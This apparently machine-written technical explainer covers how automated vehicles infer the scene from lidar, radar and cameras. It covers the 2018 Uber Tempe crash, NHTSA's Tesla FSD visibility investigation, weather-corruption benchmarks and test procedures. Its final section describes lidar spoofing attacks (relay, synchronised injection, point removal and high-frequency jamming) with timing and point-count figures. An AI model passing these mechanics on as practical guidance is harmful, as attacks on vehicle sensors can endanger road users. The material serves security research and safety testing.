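# How reliably automated vehicles infer the driving scene from noisy or spoofed sensors

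## How a driving system infers the scene around it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The computer needs a current estimate of the vehicle's surroundings: other road users, lanes, signs, free space, weather and visibility. Sensors measure these only indirectly. A camera records brightness, a lidar (a laser rangefinder that scans its surroundings) records when pulses of light return, and a radar records radio echoes. Scene inference means estimating the surroundings from such data, and every decision to brake or steer depends on it.

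Manufacturers disagree about which sensors a driving system needs. Waymo (2024), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, presented a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, whose overlapping views reach up to 500 m. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it would begin fully autonomous operation with this system. Tesla, by contrast, started to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's summary of its investigation.

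The effect of an error in the inferred scene depends partly on who is there to catch it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away under set conditions but must take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 need nobody behind the wheel, though Level 4 operates only within limits. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, a trucking-press article, identifies Mercedes' Drive Pilot as the only system on the consumer market above Level 2. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system for certain roads in California and Nevada.

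A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. The fallback is how the vehicle responds when its perception is unreliable, by slowing down, handing over to the driver or stopping. Driverless cars can only slow down or stop, since handing over requires a driver-assistance system that detects the need in time.

### What each sensor measures

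The most common type of automotive lidar fires a pulse of a few nanoseconds and times the echo. The pulse travels out and back, so the distance is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ the delay. A delay of 100 nanoseconds corresponds to 15 m, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm. The lidar repeats the measurement at many horizontal and vertical angles to build a point cloud, as Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues explain in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023). Fewer beams hit an object the farther away it is. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 14 of them land on an adult at 50 m, and three or four at 100 m.

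Detecting a lidar echo is harder than timing it, because sunlight reflected from the same surface also reaches the detector and makes its output fluctuate. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) analyzes how this limits range. The echo weakens with the square of the distance, and absorption and scattering in the air weaken it further. The reflected sunlight hardly weakens, because the area of surface within the receiver's view also grows with the square of the distance. Beyond some distance, the echo is too weak to distinguish from the fluctuations.

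The circuit therefore registers a return only when the voltage crosses a threshold U. Guo treats the background as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that noise alone crosses the threshold in one comparison is then

P = ½ − ½ erf(U / (σ√2)),

which at U = 5σ comes to less than 3 in 10 million. An echo whose peak just equals the threshold gets through half the time, and Guo takes the distance at which this happens as the lidar's maximum range. In his example the circuit listens for 4 microseconds, long enough for an echo from 600 m, and makes 400 comparisons in that time. A return registered at the limit is then genuine with a probability of 99.977%. So half the echoes go missing at maximum range, while only about one registered return in 4,300 is false. A lower threshold would pick up more faint objects and more phantom points along with them.

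Most automotive radar instead transmits continuously, sweeping its frequency upward in short ramps, or chirps, that repeat in the saw-tooth pattern that *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) describes. An echo from an object at distance d returns after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. During that delay, the transmitter's frequency rises by the chirp slope S times the delay. Mixing the outgoing and incoming signals produces a tone at this frequency difference, called the beat frequency f, so d = cf/(2S). With a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, a beat frequency of 10 MHz puts the object at 50 m. Several objects produce several tones, which a Fourier transform separates.

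*The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors* (Iovescu and Rao, 2020), a primer from the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that the same reflected signal also gives velocity and angle. *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (Nissov and Alexis, 2026) gives the mathematics for radars flown on drones, and the same principle applies to cars. Between one chirp and the next, a moving object shifts by a fraction of a millimetre, which changes the phase of its echo by Δφ. The speed is v = λΔφ/(4πT), where λ is the wavelength and T is the length of a chirp. Phase repeats after a full turn, so different speeds can produce the same reading. At a wavelength of 4 mm and with chirps of 40 microseconds, the radar gives a false speed for anything that approaches or recedes faster than 25 m/s (90 km/h), unless further processing resolves the ambiguity.

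This Doppler measurement covers only motion along the line of sight. A pedestrian who crosses the road at right angles, well ahead of the car, has nearly the same Doppler reading as a lamp post. The system has to infer her sideways motion from her changing angle, which radar measures poorly. The chirp just described can separate two objects 12.5 cm apart in range, but the angle estimate depends on phase differences between a limited number of antennas. Since the phase difference follows the sine of the angle, a given phase error produces twice as large an angular error at 60 degrees off-axis as straight ahead. Nissov and Alexis describe the sparse, noisy point clouds from these radars as a lasting obstacle to the radars' use.

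A camera records colour and fine texture, which let a driving system read traffic lights and signs. Each pixel gives an object's direction but not its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.70 m adult at 50 m and a 1.36 m child at 40 m both appear 68 pixels tall. Software has to infer depth from learned object sizes, the point where feet meet the road, motion, or a second camera. Two such cameras mounted 30 cm apart record an object at 50 m with an offset of 12 pixels between their images. A matching error of one pixel changes the estimated distance to 46 m or 55 m. For an object at 100 m, the same error changes the estimate to 86 m or 120 m.

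### One pedestrian, from echo to plan

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists what the software computed from one fraction of a second to the next. The system is now old, but few public documents show in such detail how a driving system inferred the scene around it.

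The car had a roof lidar with a range of over 100 m, eight radars that reached up to 180 m, and eleven cameras. It was travelling at 44 mph, about 20 m/s. Radar detected Herzberg first, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was a little over 100 m away. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

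The system turns this raw data into a plan in several stages. Detection groups points or pixels into an object, and classification labels it, for example as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" in Uber's software. Sensor fusion combines data or detections from several sensors into one estimate. Tracking links an object's detections across successive frames to estimate its position and velocity. Prediction extends that track over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path that avoids the predicted positions of objects.

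In the Tempe crash, the problem was how the software's classification and tracking interacted. The software labelled the radar detection "vehicle". From the lidar data it derived "other", then "vehicle", then switched between the two several times, and changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. Each time the label changed, it discarded the object's tracking history. Without that history it had no velocity estimate, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label held briefly, the software instead predicted that the object would travel along the neighbouring lane as a vehicle or bicycle. Neither prediction put the object in the car's path.

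At 1.5 seconds the software went back to "other", placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it returned to "bicycle" and placed her fully in the lane. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than its design limits permitted. It also withheld any braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms. The lidar threshold involves the same trade-off at the sensing stage, since it reduces false detections but can cause the system to miss a real object or detect it late.

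Uber's system never classified the person it hit as a pedestrian. Its design did not consider people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber tested the car by day and night at up to 45 mph on urban roads, where people do cross that way. The human operator also failed as a backup. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it.

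Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the developer's own estimate for a scene it had studied closely, but it is plausible because radar and lidar had both detected her by then.

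### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

Uber's system was a modular stack, in which separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control pass results from one to the next. In *SoK* (security researchers' label for a survey that organizes a field), Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) use z for the sensor data at time t, x for the estimated state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and u for the control output. Perception turns z into x, planning and control turn x into u, and u moves the car, which changes the next z. A closed-loop test includes this effect of the system's decisions on its later sensor data, while replaying recorded data leaves it out.

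An end-to-end model replaces the separate programs with one neural network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Xu and colleagues left such models out of their 2022 survey because they considered them unready for commercial use. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies now pursuing them. Waymo, which has an interest in the matter as a competitor, told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates.

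Waymo's own design lies in between, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls it a hybrid. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects and numerical summaries for later stages. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, runs alongside it and handles scenes that need more interpretation. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both feeding a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and chooses the car's actions.

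A driving system's architecture affects how its inferred scene can be checked. A modular stack produces a list of objects that can be compared with the actual scene. A purely end-to-end model need not produce such a list, and without one, a mistake about the scene may show only in how the car drives. Research on attacks has concentrated on modular systems. A second *SoK* survey, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), analyses 121 papers and also excludes end-to-end driving, so its findings can't be applied to end-to-end systems without further tests.

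### Six ways the scene can be wrong

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost object | The scene contains an object that does not exist | False laser echoes form a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes for it |
| Missed object | A real object is absent from the scene | FSD lost or never detected the vehicle ahead in crashes that NHTSA reviewed |
| Wrong position or speed | The object is there, but misplaced or with a false motion | The software in Tempe treated a walking woman as stationary |
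| Wrong class | The object carries the wrong label | The same software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| Late detection | A correct entry arrives too late for the car to use it well | A child steps out from behind a parked car and enters the scene half a second late |
| Wrong context | The system misjudges the conditions it is driving in | The system takes fog for clear air |

One error often produces the next. In Tempe, the system assigned the wrong class, so it estimated the wrong speed and recognized the danger late. At 20 m/s, a car travels 10 m during a half-second delay. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that the company keeps a fast fusion component alongside its slower language model for cases such as an object appearing from behind a parked car.

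Wrong context is harder to spot because the system may still identify every object in the scene correctly. A system that mistakes fog for clear air will read an empty point cloud or a blank image as an empty road. NHTSA has been investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's FSD since October 2024. Its investigators identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, in a population of about 2.4 million vehicles. In the crashes they reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to its degradation detection might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigators also suspect under-reporting because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling. These observations are not a finding of a defect. NHTSA moved the case to an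 engineering analysis in March 2026 and requested more data from Tesla in July in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

### Noise has a probability, an attacker has capabilities

Degradation is a loss of sensor quality caused by weather, light, dirt, wear or misalignment rather than by an attacker. In spoofing, someone deliberately feeds a sensor signals or objects that make it report something false. The two main effects are injection, which creates a ghost object, and removal, which makes a real one disappear. Jamming floods the sensor with signals so that it cannot report what is there. Xu and colleagues leave jamming aside because they consider it crude and generally easy to detect, though a car that has lost its sensors still needs a fallback.

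Probabilities describe sensor noise well. Guo's false-alarm rate is typical in that nobody can tell which comparison will misfire, but the share over millions of comparisons is predictable. Suppose a detector misses a plainly visible pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, independently each time. At ten frames per second, the probability of missing the pedestrian for a full second would be 1 in 10²⁰. Fog and dirt break this independence because they spoil successive frames and sometimes several sensors together, so a sound noise model has to allow for that. An attacker who can cause a miss can also produce ten in a row by keeping the equipment running for that second. Unlike fog, the attack can be timed for the moment a pedestrian steps off the kerb at a chosen junction.

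An error rate measured in ordinary driving therefore does not predict how a system will perform under attack. Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. Xu and colleagues adopt the standard one, in which the attacker has no access to the vehicle, its settings or its software and can only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensor data. A threat model also covers what the attacker knows. Sato and colleagues class a lidar attack as white-box if the attacker must know the sensor's scanning pattern in advance to fire in step with it, and as black-box if the attack works without that knowledge.

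Zhang and colleagues also grade the error an attack produces by its precision and continuity. Precision is the degree of control over the error, and continuity is how steadily the error lasts from frame to frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium grade for continuity. These grades help show whether false data will survive the later stages of the chain. A ghost vehicle placed right in front of the car is the most direct way to cause an emergency stop, but objects closer than 5 m remain difficult to fake against modern lidars and robust detectors. A moving ghost at medium range is more feasible. If it persists over enough frames, the tracking stage accepts it, and the prediction stage may then project that it will collide with the car.

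Experiments can measure how often an attacker with a given set of capabilities succeeds, since even a well-equipped attacker fails in some attempts. However, we cannot use records of past driving to estimate how likely someone is to attempt an attack, or where.

The assessment of an inferred scene follows this division. It starts with how weather, light and dirt affect each sensor, then covers what an attacker can do to lidar, radar and cameras. Next it covers how sensor fusion, calibrated uncertainty (stated confidence that matches how often the inference is right) and checks during driving can help. The last two steps are to trace how the remaining error affects braking and steering, and then to judge whether the evidence is sufficient for the system's operational design domain.

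## Measuring what weather, light and dirt do to each sensor

Fog's effect is the easiest to calculate, because one number describes the fog's density for both a camera and a lidar. Each metre of uniform fog scatters or absorbs the same small fraction β of the light passing through it, so a fraction exp(-βd) remains after d metres. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of the light remains. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility, or about 0.03 per metre when visibility is 100 m.

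Fog weakens the light reaching a camera from an object of brightness L to L·exp(-βd), where d is the object's distance and β is the fog's extinction coefficient. The fog also scatters daylight into the same line of sight, adding A·(1 − exp(-βd)), where A is the brightness of the foggy horizon. Subtracting A from the sum leaves (L − A)·exp(-βd), so the contrast between object and horizon falls as exp(-βd). A lidar's own light crosses the fog on the way out and back, so its echo falls as exp(-2βd). *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to add fog to recorded lidar scans. For an object 50 m away in 100 m visibility, βd is 1.5, so the camera keeps 22% of the contrast and the lidar keeps 5% of the echo.

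Whether 5% is enough depends on how strong the echo would be in clear air. The lidar may still detect a reflective number plate when it misses a dark coat. The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, so a lidar that can just detect an object at a distance R₀ in clear air will detect it in fog up to the distance R at which R·exp(βR) = R₀. For R₀ = 200 m and β = 0.03 per metre, R is about 48 m. A lidar with twice the clear-air range, which requires four times the sensitivity, would reach only 62 m in the same fog. These figures assume that fog weakens infrared light about as much as visible light, which is roughly true because most fog droplets are larger than either wavelength.

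Droplets also reflect part of the pulse back to the sensor, and this backscatter can be stronger than the echo from the object. Kong and colleagues calculate both echoes for every point in a scan and keep the stronger one. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point moves from the object to empty air. Fog can therefore hide a car and put false points in front of it.

A test team can measure the fog's extinction coefficient, β, with the vehicle's own sensors. If a board 50 m away returns 5% of the raw lidar echo intensity it returned in clear air, then β = −ln(0.05)/(2 × 50), or 0.03 per metre. The camera gives a second estimate, because at a fixed exposure and in similar daylight, the brightness difference between the black and white halves of a board at distance d falls to exp(−βd) times its clear-air value. If the two estimates disagree widely, something other than uniform fog, such as water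 on the lens, is affecting a sensor.

### Rain, snow and dirt in front of a lidar

Raindrops and snowflakes are larger and sparser than fog droplets, so they hit some beams and miss others. Kong and colleagues place flakes at random in each beam's path and calculate how much of the beam each flake reflects or blocks. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) simulates rain of 12 and 40 mm per hour from the known distribution of drop sizes. The simulated rain deletes more points at longer range and adds false returns close to the sensor. Spray from a truck produces similar false returns, but they cluster behind the truck, and a detector may mistake them for a solid object.

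A wet road also removes lidar points, because the water film reflects much of the pulse away from the car. Kong and colleagues model films from 0.2 to 1.2 mm deep and delete every ground point whose echo drops below the noise floor. A gap in the point cloud can therefore be either a drivable wet road or a hole.

Dust and insects on the sensor's cover block beams. Kong and colleagues' benchmark simulates this by removing between 16 and 48 of a lidar's 64 beams. The lidar in the earlier example got about 14 points from an adult at 50 m, and losing every second row would leave about seven. Black paint absorbs so much infrared light that even a nearby black car may return almost nothing, which the benchmark simulates by deleting 75% to 95% of the points on vehicles. Pulses from another car's lidar can also register as echoes and scatter stray points through the scan. This effect, called crosstalk,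 can happen in ordinary traffic without an attacker.

### Glare, darkness and a dirty lens

Low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate a camera's pixels, pushing them to their maximum value. Anything brighter is recorded at that same value, so later processing can't recover an object from the saturated area. Dirt and droplets also scatter light across the rest of the image.

In darkness, a camera collects few photons, which makes its images noisy. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the random variation is about √N, so cutting the light to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a 20-millisecond exposure in a car turning at 20 degrees per second smears the image by 0.4 degrees, or about 14 pixels, while an adult at 50 m is only about 20 pixels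 wide. Lidar needs no daylight, and in the Tempe crash it detected the pedestrian well before she became visible on camera.

Evidence on dirty lenses comes from K-Radar, a dataset of real drives in good and bad weather with a camera, a lidar and an imaging radar. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the dataset's 58 sequences by how far snow, rain or fog obscured the camera image. Of these, 21 were clear, 28 partly obscured and 9 fully obscured. On the fully obscured sequences, a detector using lidar and radar scored 59.0 out of 100. When they added the camera and retrained the whole detector, the score fell to 55.6, and a second detector's score fell from 38.8 to 25.4. Adding a blocked camera can therefore make detection worse, a problem that fusion designs for bad weather try to solve.

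### Radar has other weaknesses

Fog droplets are tiny compared with a radar wavelength of about 4 mm, so they scatter very little of the signal. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the signal somewhat. Radar's main problems also occur in clear weather.

Radar multipath occurs when a signal reaches the receiver by way of another surface. If a car drives 3 m from a metal guard rail, an echo that bounces off the rail on both legs can place a ghost car 3 m beyond the rail. The ghost moves with the real car, so the tracking software may treat it as real. Clutter consists of real echoes from things that do not matter for driving, such as manhole covers or a bridge overhead. A radar with poor vertical resolution cannot easily distinguish the bridge from a stopped car beneath it, and discarding all stationary echoes would remove the car as well as the bridge.

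Angular resolution likewise limits how well a radar separates objects horizontally. A radar with N receiving channels spaced half a wavelength apart can separate two objects straight ahead if they are at least about 2/N radians apart. With 12 channels, that is 9.5 degrees, or more than 8 m at a distance of 50 m, so the radar may not distinguish a pedestrian from a parked van beside them. Imaging radars use many more channels to reduce this minimum separation.

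Other cars' radars also add noise. When another radar's chirp crosses the receiver's frequency band, it usually produces a short burst that raises the noise across many distances at once. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a sixteenfold rise in noise halves the range at which the radar can detect it. If the other chirp has nearly the same slope and timing as the receiver's own, it can produce a ghost object instead. Yazgan and colleagues list multipath and sensor-dependent noise among the effects missing from their radar data.

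### Motion, misalignment and late data

Some errors come from the car's motion, the alignment of its sensors and delays in their data. At 20 m/s, a car moves 2 m during a lidar scan that takes a tenth of a second, so the software has to shift each point to correct for the motion. If its estimate of the car's rotation is off by one degree, a point 50 m away ends up 87 cm from its true position. A one-degree misalignment between camera and lidar produces an offset of the same size between image and point cloud. If one sensor's data arrives a tenth of a second late, an object that the car is approaching at 20 m/s appears 2 m too far away.

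These faults develop gradually and can't be predicted from the weather. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* that the creators of ONCE, a research dataset, had to recalibrate their sensors almost every day.

### How a corruption benchmark works

A weaker echo matters only if it makes the detector miss something. To measure this, researchers alter the sensor data in a public dataset by a known procedure (a "corruption") and run the same detector on the original and altered versions. The objects' true positions stay the same, so researchers can reuse the original labels.

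*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied this method to camera images, using 15 corruptions at five severities each. It also barred developers from training on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance under conditions absent from the training data.

Dong and colleagues extended the method to 3D detection with lidar and cameras. They defined 27 corruptions in five groups (weather, sensor, motion, object and alignment), each at five severities, and applied them to three driving datasets to produce KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions because the original KITTI data lacks what the other three need. Robo3D covers lidar alone, with eight corruptions at three severities, and tests 34 models. It also calls two of its datasets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so a score under either name is hard to interpret without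 knowing which benchmark it comes from. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that applies several corruptions, including bad weather, to the lidar and camera data in nuScenes. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) note in *ATLAS* that all of these benchmarks cover natural degradation but leave out deliberate attacks.

The usual score for object detection is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. AP averages precision over many levels of recall, on a scale up to 100. The definition of a correct detection varies by dataset. For cars in KITTI, the predicted and true boxes must overlap by at least 70% of their combined volume. nuScenes instead uses the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground. It averages AP over ten classes to give mean average precision (mAP).

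Dong and colleagues express the loss in average precision (AP) as relative corruption error, (AP_clean − AP_corrupted)/AP_clean. Kong and colleagues instead divide a detector's error by that of a fixed baseline, so a value of 90 means 10% less error than the baseline. They also report how much of its clean score each detector retains. The choice of measure affects the ranking, because newer detectors in Robo3D often make fewer errors in total but retain a smaller share of their clean score.

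### What the scores show, and what they leave open

The table gives mAP on Dong and colleagues' version of nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severities. They measured CenterPoint, BEVFormer and BEVFusion. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), who developed RoboDistill, reported its figures in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*.

| Condition | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) | RoboDistill, 2026 (both) |
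|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 | 68.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 54.2 | 41.7 | 64.4 | 68.6 |
| Gaussian camera noise | – | 15.0 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Camera motion blur | – | 19.8 | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| Part of lidar's field of view lost | 20.8 | – | 27.2 | 47.3 |
| Error in correcting for the car's motion | 11.0 | – | 27.6 | 48.3 |
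| One sensor's data out of date | – | – | 49.0 | 59.9 |

The detectors that use lidar lose the most from missing parts of the scan and wrong corrections for the car's motion. Both problems remain serious for the 2026 model. Weather, by contrast, seems almost solved, since RoboDistill loses less than 4% of its score in each of the four weather conditions.

Song and colleagues pretrained RoboDistill's image network on all the corruption types in the benchmark, which the 2019 rule would have prohibited. In their comparison on KITTI-C, the system scored 56.8 in rain with a general-purpose image network and 86.8 with the specially pretrained one. On nuScenes-C, the same change raised the rain score only from 66.2 to 68.8, perhaps because nuScenes already contains rainy drives. These results show that a detector can learn to cope with a known corruption, but how it would handle an unfamiliar kind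 of rain remains open.

The columns for different sensors are also hard to compare. Snow lowers the camera detector's score by 86% and the lidar detector's by 6%, but Dong and colleagues used a physical simulation for the lidar's snow and added visual effects to the camera images. Song and colleagues point out that the severity levels do not correspond to physical units such as snowfall or visibility. Robo3D's light, moderate and heavy fog levels differ in backscatter, but the attenuation coefficient is drawn at random from the same list for all three, so "heavy fog" has no single visibility to compare with an operational design domain.

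Even for a single sensor, the ranking of conditions by how much they reduce performance changes with the dataset. On KITTI-C, the lidar detector SECOND loses 36% of its AP in snow and 9% in fog. On nuScenes-C, CenterPoint loses 6% in snow and 26% in fog. Kong and colleagues also found, in their own tests, that snow degraded detectors trained on 64-beam lidar data more than those trained on the sparser nuScenes scans. Misalignment between camera and lidar halves the score of one fusion detector on KITTI-C (from 85.9 to 43.0) but barely changes BEVFusion's score on nuScenes-C (68.5 to 68.4). Differences in the detectors and the alignment errors, along with KITTI's stricter overlap rule, may all contribute. A percentage from either benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of how the same fault would affect another car.

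### Does synthetic weather predict real losses?

Dong and colleagues report that their synthetic weather affects detectors in ways consistent with real bad weather, though they accept that a gap remains between the two. Their sunlight results give some reason to doubt that consistency. BEVFormer's performance doesn't drop in simulated strong sun, yet glare is among the conditions that NHTSA's investigators linked to camera failures in Tesla's system. The simulated sun probably lacks the saturation that makes real glare dangerous, although the comparison is loose because BEVFormer and Tesla's software are different models.

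The effect of weather is hard to isolate using existing datasets of real driving in bad weather, such as Seeing Through Fog. Dong and colleagues explain that these datasets come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data, so a lower score may reflect the place or the equipment rather than the weather. For camera images, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) cites ACDC, a dataset of real scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night.

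K-Radar uses the same kind of equipment throughout, but its scenes change along with the weather. Park and colleagues tested a lidar-radar detector called L4DR on the dataset's sedans. In bird's-eye view, L4DR's AP was 76.8 in normal weather, 53.8 in heavy snow and 89.7 in fog. The snow result looks like a substantial loss. The foggy drives must have contained easier scenes, since fog itself can't help detection, and two detectors that rely on camera and radar also scored far higher in fog than in normal weather.

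Yazgan and colleagues ran into the same problem with MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. Their lidar-only detector scored 17.7 in clear or overcast weather and 25.8 in fog. They attribute the higher score in fog to the choice of scenes. All the foggy scenes were on highways, where fewer objects block one another. In their simulated benchmark, where fog was added to otherwise identical scenes, a lidar-only system's score fell from 69.5 to 36.0 in light traffic.

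In real snow, at least, detectors scored lower, as expected. L4DR lost 30% of its AP between normal weather and heavy snow in K-Radar, and a second lidar-radar detector lost 42%. Those losses are close to the 36% for SECOND on KITTI-C and several times those on nuScenes-C, but the detectors, scenes and scoring rules all differ, so the similarity may be chance. Synthetic weather is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing two versions of the same detector, but these results don't justify using it to predict how often a detector will miss objects on the road.

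Some simulators do not degrade every sensor in bad weather. Yazgan and colleagues explain that in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, weather changes the camera images but does not affect the lidar or radar. Simulated lidar rays pass through fog as if it were clear air, so a test in unmodified CARLA fog would make a lidar-based car look far safer than it is. Yazgan and colleagues added physical fog and rain effects for the lidar but left the radar unchanged, because earlier studies had found only negligible effects on radar and no validated model was available. Their radar-camera system then scored almost the same in fog as in clear weather (60.8 against 60.6 in light traffic), partly because the simulation assumed that fog does not affect radar. On the real truck data, simply adding radar to the lidar detector slightly lowered its score in both clear weather and fog.

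### A procedure for one vehicle

A useful test starts from the vehicle's operational design domain. For example, a driverless taxi might operate day and night on roads with speeds up to 20 m/s, in rain and moderate fog but not in snow. Its tests should include unlit streets, low sun, spray, worn or dirty sensors and slight misalignment. They should also combine some conditions, such as rain at night with oncoming headlights. Robo3D leaves out such combinations, but they matter. When Dong and colleagues added noise to lidar and camera data at the same time, a fusion detector did worse than detectors using lidar alone.

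Tests need to measure the severity of each condition in physical units, such as metres of visibility, millimetres of rain per hour, the share of the lens covered, degrees of misalignment, or milliseconds of delay. Simulated fog should use the same attenuation coefficient, β, for the camera images and the lidar echoes. The range of severities should extend somewhat beyond the operational design domain, because fog can thicken during a trip and the car must still recognize that it has to slow down or stop.

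The team can then check its simulator against real fog by driving the same route with the same sensors in clear weather and in fog, measuring the fog's β, and adding simulated fog with that β to the clear recording. If the detector misses similar objects at similar distances in the real and simulated fog, the team has reason to use the simulator for similar fog densities that it rarely encounters on the road. If not, the team needs to improve the simulator before relying on its results. The team must also keep the corruptions used in the final test out of the training data.

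The results should show misses by distance and object type alongside the average score. At 20 m/s, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. Suppose a test contains 100 pedestrians, and fog makes the detector miss only the ten who are between 50 and 70 m away. Overall recall is still 90%, but the car has missed every pedestrian at the distances where it should begin to brake. An average over all severities can also hide poor detection in dense fog if the detector does well in light fog.

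The results should also include the number of independent encounters. With no misses in 300 independent encounters, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Thirty successive frames of one pedestrian in the same fog count as one encounter.

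## Establishing what an attacker can do to lidar

A lidar registers any sufficiently strong light of its own wavelength that arrives during a measurement, whether or not that light is an echo. An attacker with a strong enough laser can therefore replace the real echo with a false one. The lidar computes distance from arrival time, so the attacker sets the false point's distance by timing the laser pulse. The lidar takes direction from its own scan, so the attacker can only move the point nearer or farther along the beam just fired.

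### How false light creates or removes an object

The oldest of these attacks, the relay attack, dates from 2015 and sends a copy of the lidar's own pulse back to it. If the attacker's equipment is 50 m away, the pulse takes 167 nanoseconds to reach it and the copy takes another 167 nanoseconds to return, so the lidar reports a point at 50 m. If the equipment adds a delay, the point appears farther away. The attacker doesn't need to know the lidar's scanning pattern, but Sato and colleagues note that the false point cannot appear nearer than the equipment or in a different direction from it.

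A ghost 10 m in front of the car is more dangerous. To create it, the false light must arrive 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, but light takes 167 nanoseconds to travel from equipment 50 m away. The attacker must therefore predict when the lidar will fire and send the light 100 nanoseconds earlier. This white-box attack, called synchronised injection, also requires the attacker to observe where the lidar is in its scanning pattern.

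An attacker can use the same prediction to hide a real object. Most lidars discard returns from very short distances, where their measurements are unreliable. In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Cao and colleagues moved an object's points into this range, so the lidar discarded them. They removed about 4,000 points this way, enough to hide a pedestrian.

Sato and colleagues introduced high-frequency removal, which does not require the attacker to predict when the lidar will fire. The attacker sends pulses faster than the lidar fires, so every measurement in the affected sector contains at least one false pulse. Each false point lands at a random distance along its beam, so the object appears as scattered points instead of a recognizable shape. This is a black-box attack that removes objects by jamming. An earlier jamming attack with continuous light hid only a metal plate about 40 cm wide, for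 less than four seconds.

### Results from nine lidars

Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars, three from 2016 and 2017 and six newer ones. Almost all earlier research had used one model, the 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16. With better optics and electronics, Sato's team injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's scans, spread over more than 80 degrees. Earlier researchers had injected about 10 points in 2017 and 200 by 2020.

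A real car close ahead returns about 2,000 points. An attacker who could inject only 200 had to rely on the detector mistaking a sparse cluster for a car, but 6,000 are enough to reproduce the car's whole visible surface. Defences that look for fake cars with too few points would then fail. Individual points in the copy were still off by about 10 cm within a scan, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between scans. If scans are a tenth of a second apart, that shift looks like a speed of 3.5 m/s, which gives tracking software some chance of detecting that a supposedly parked car is not staying still.

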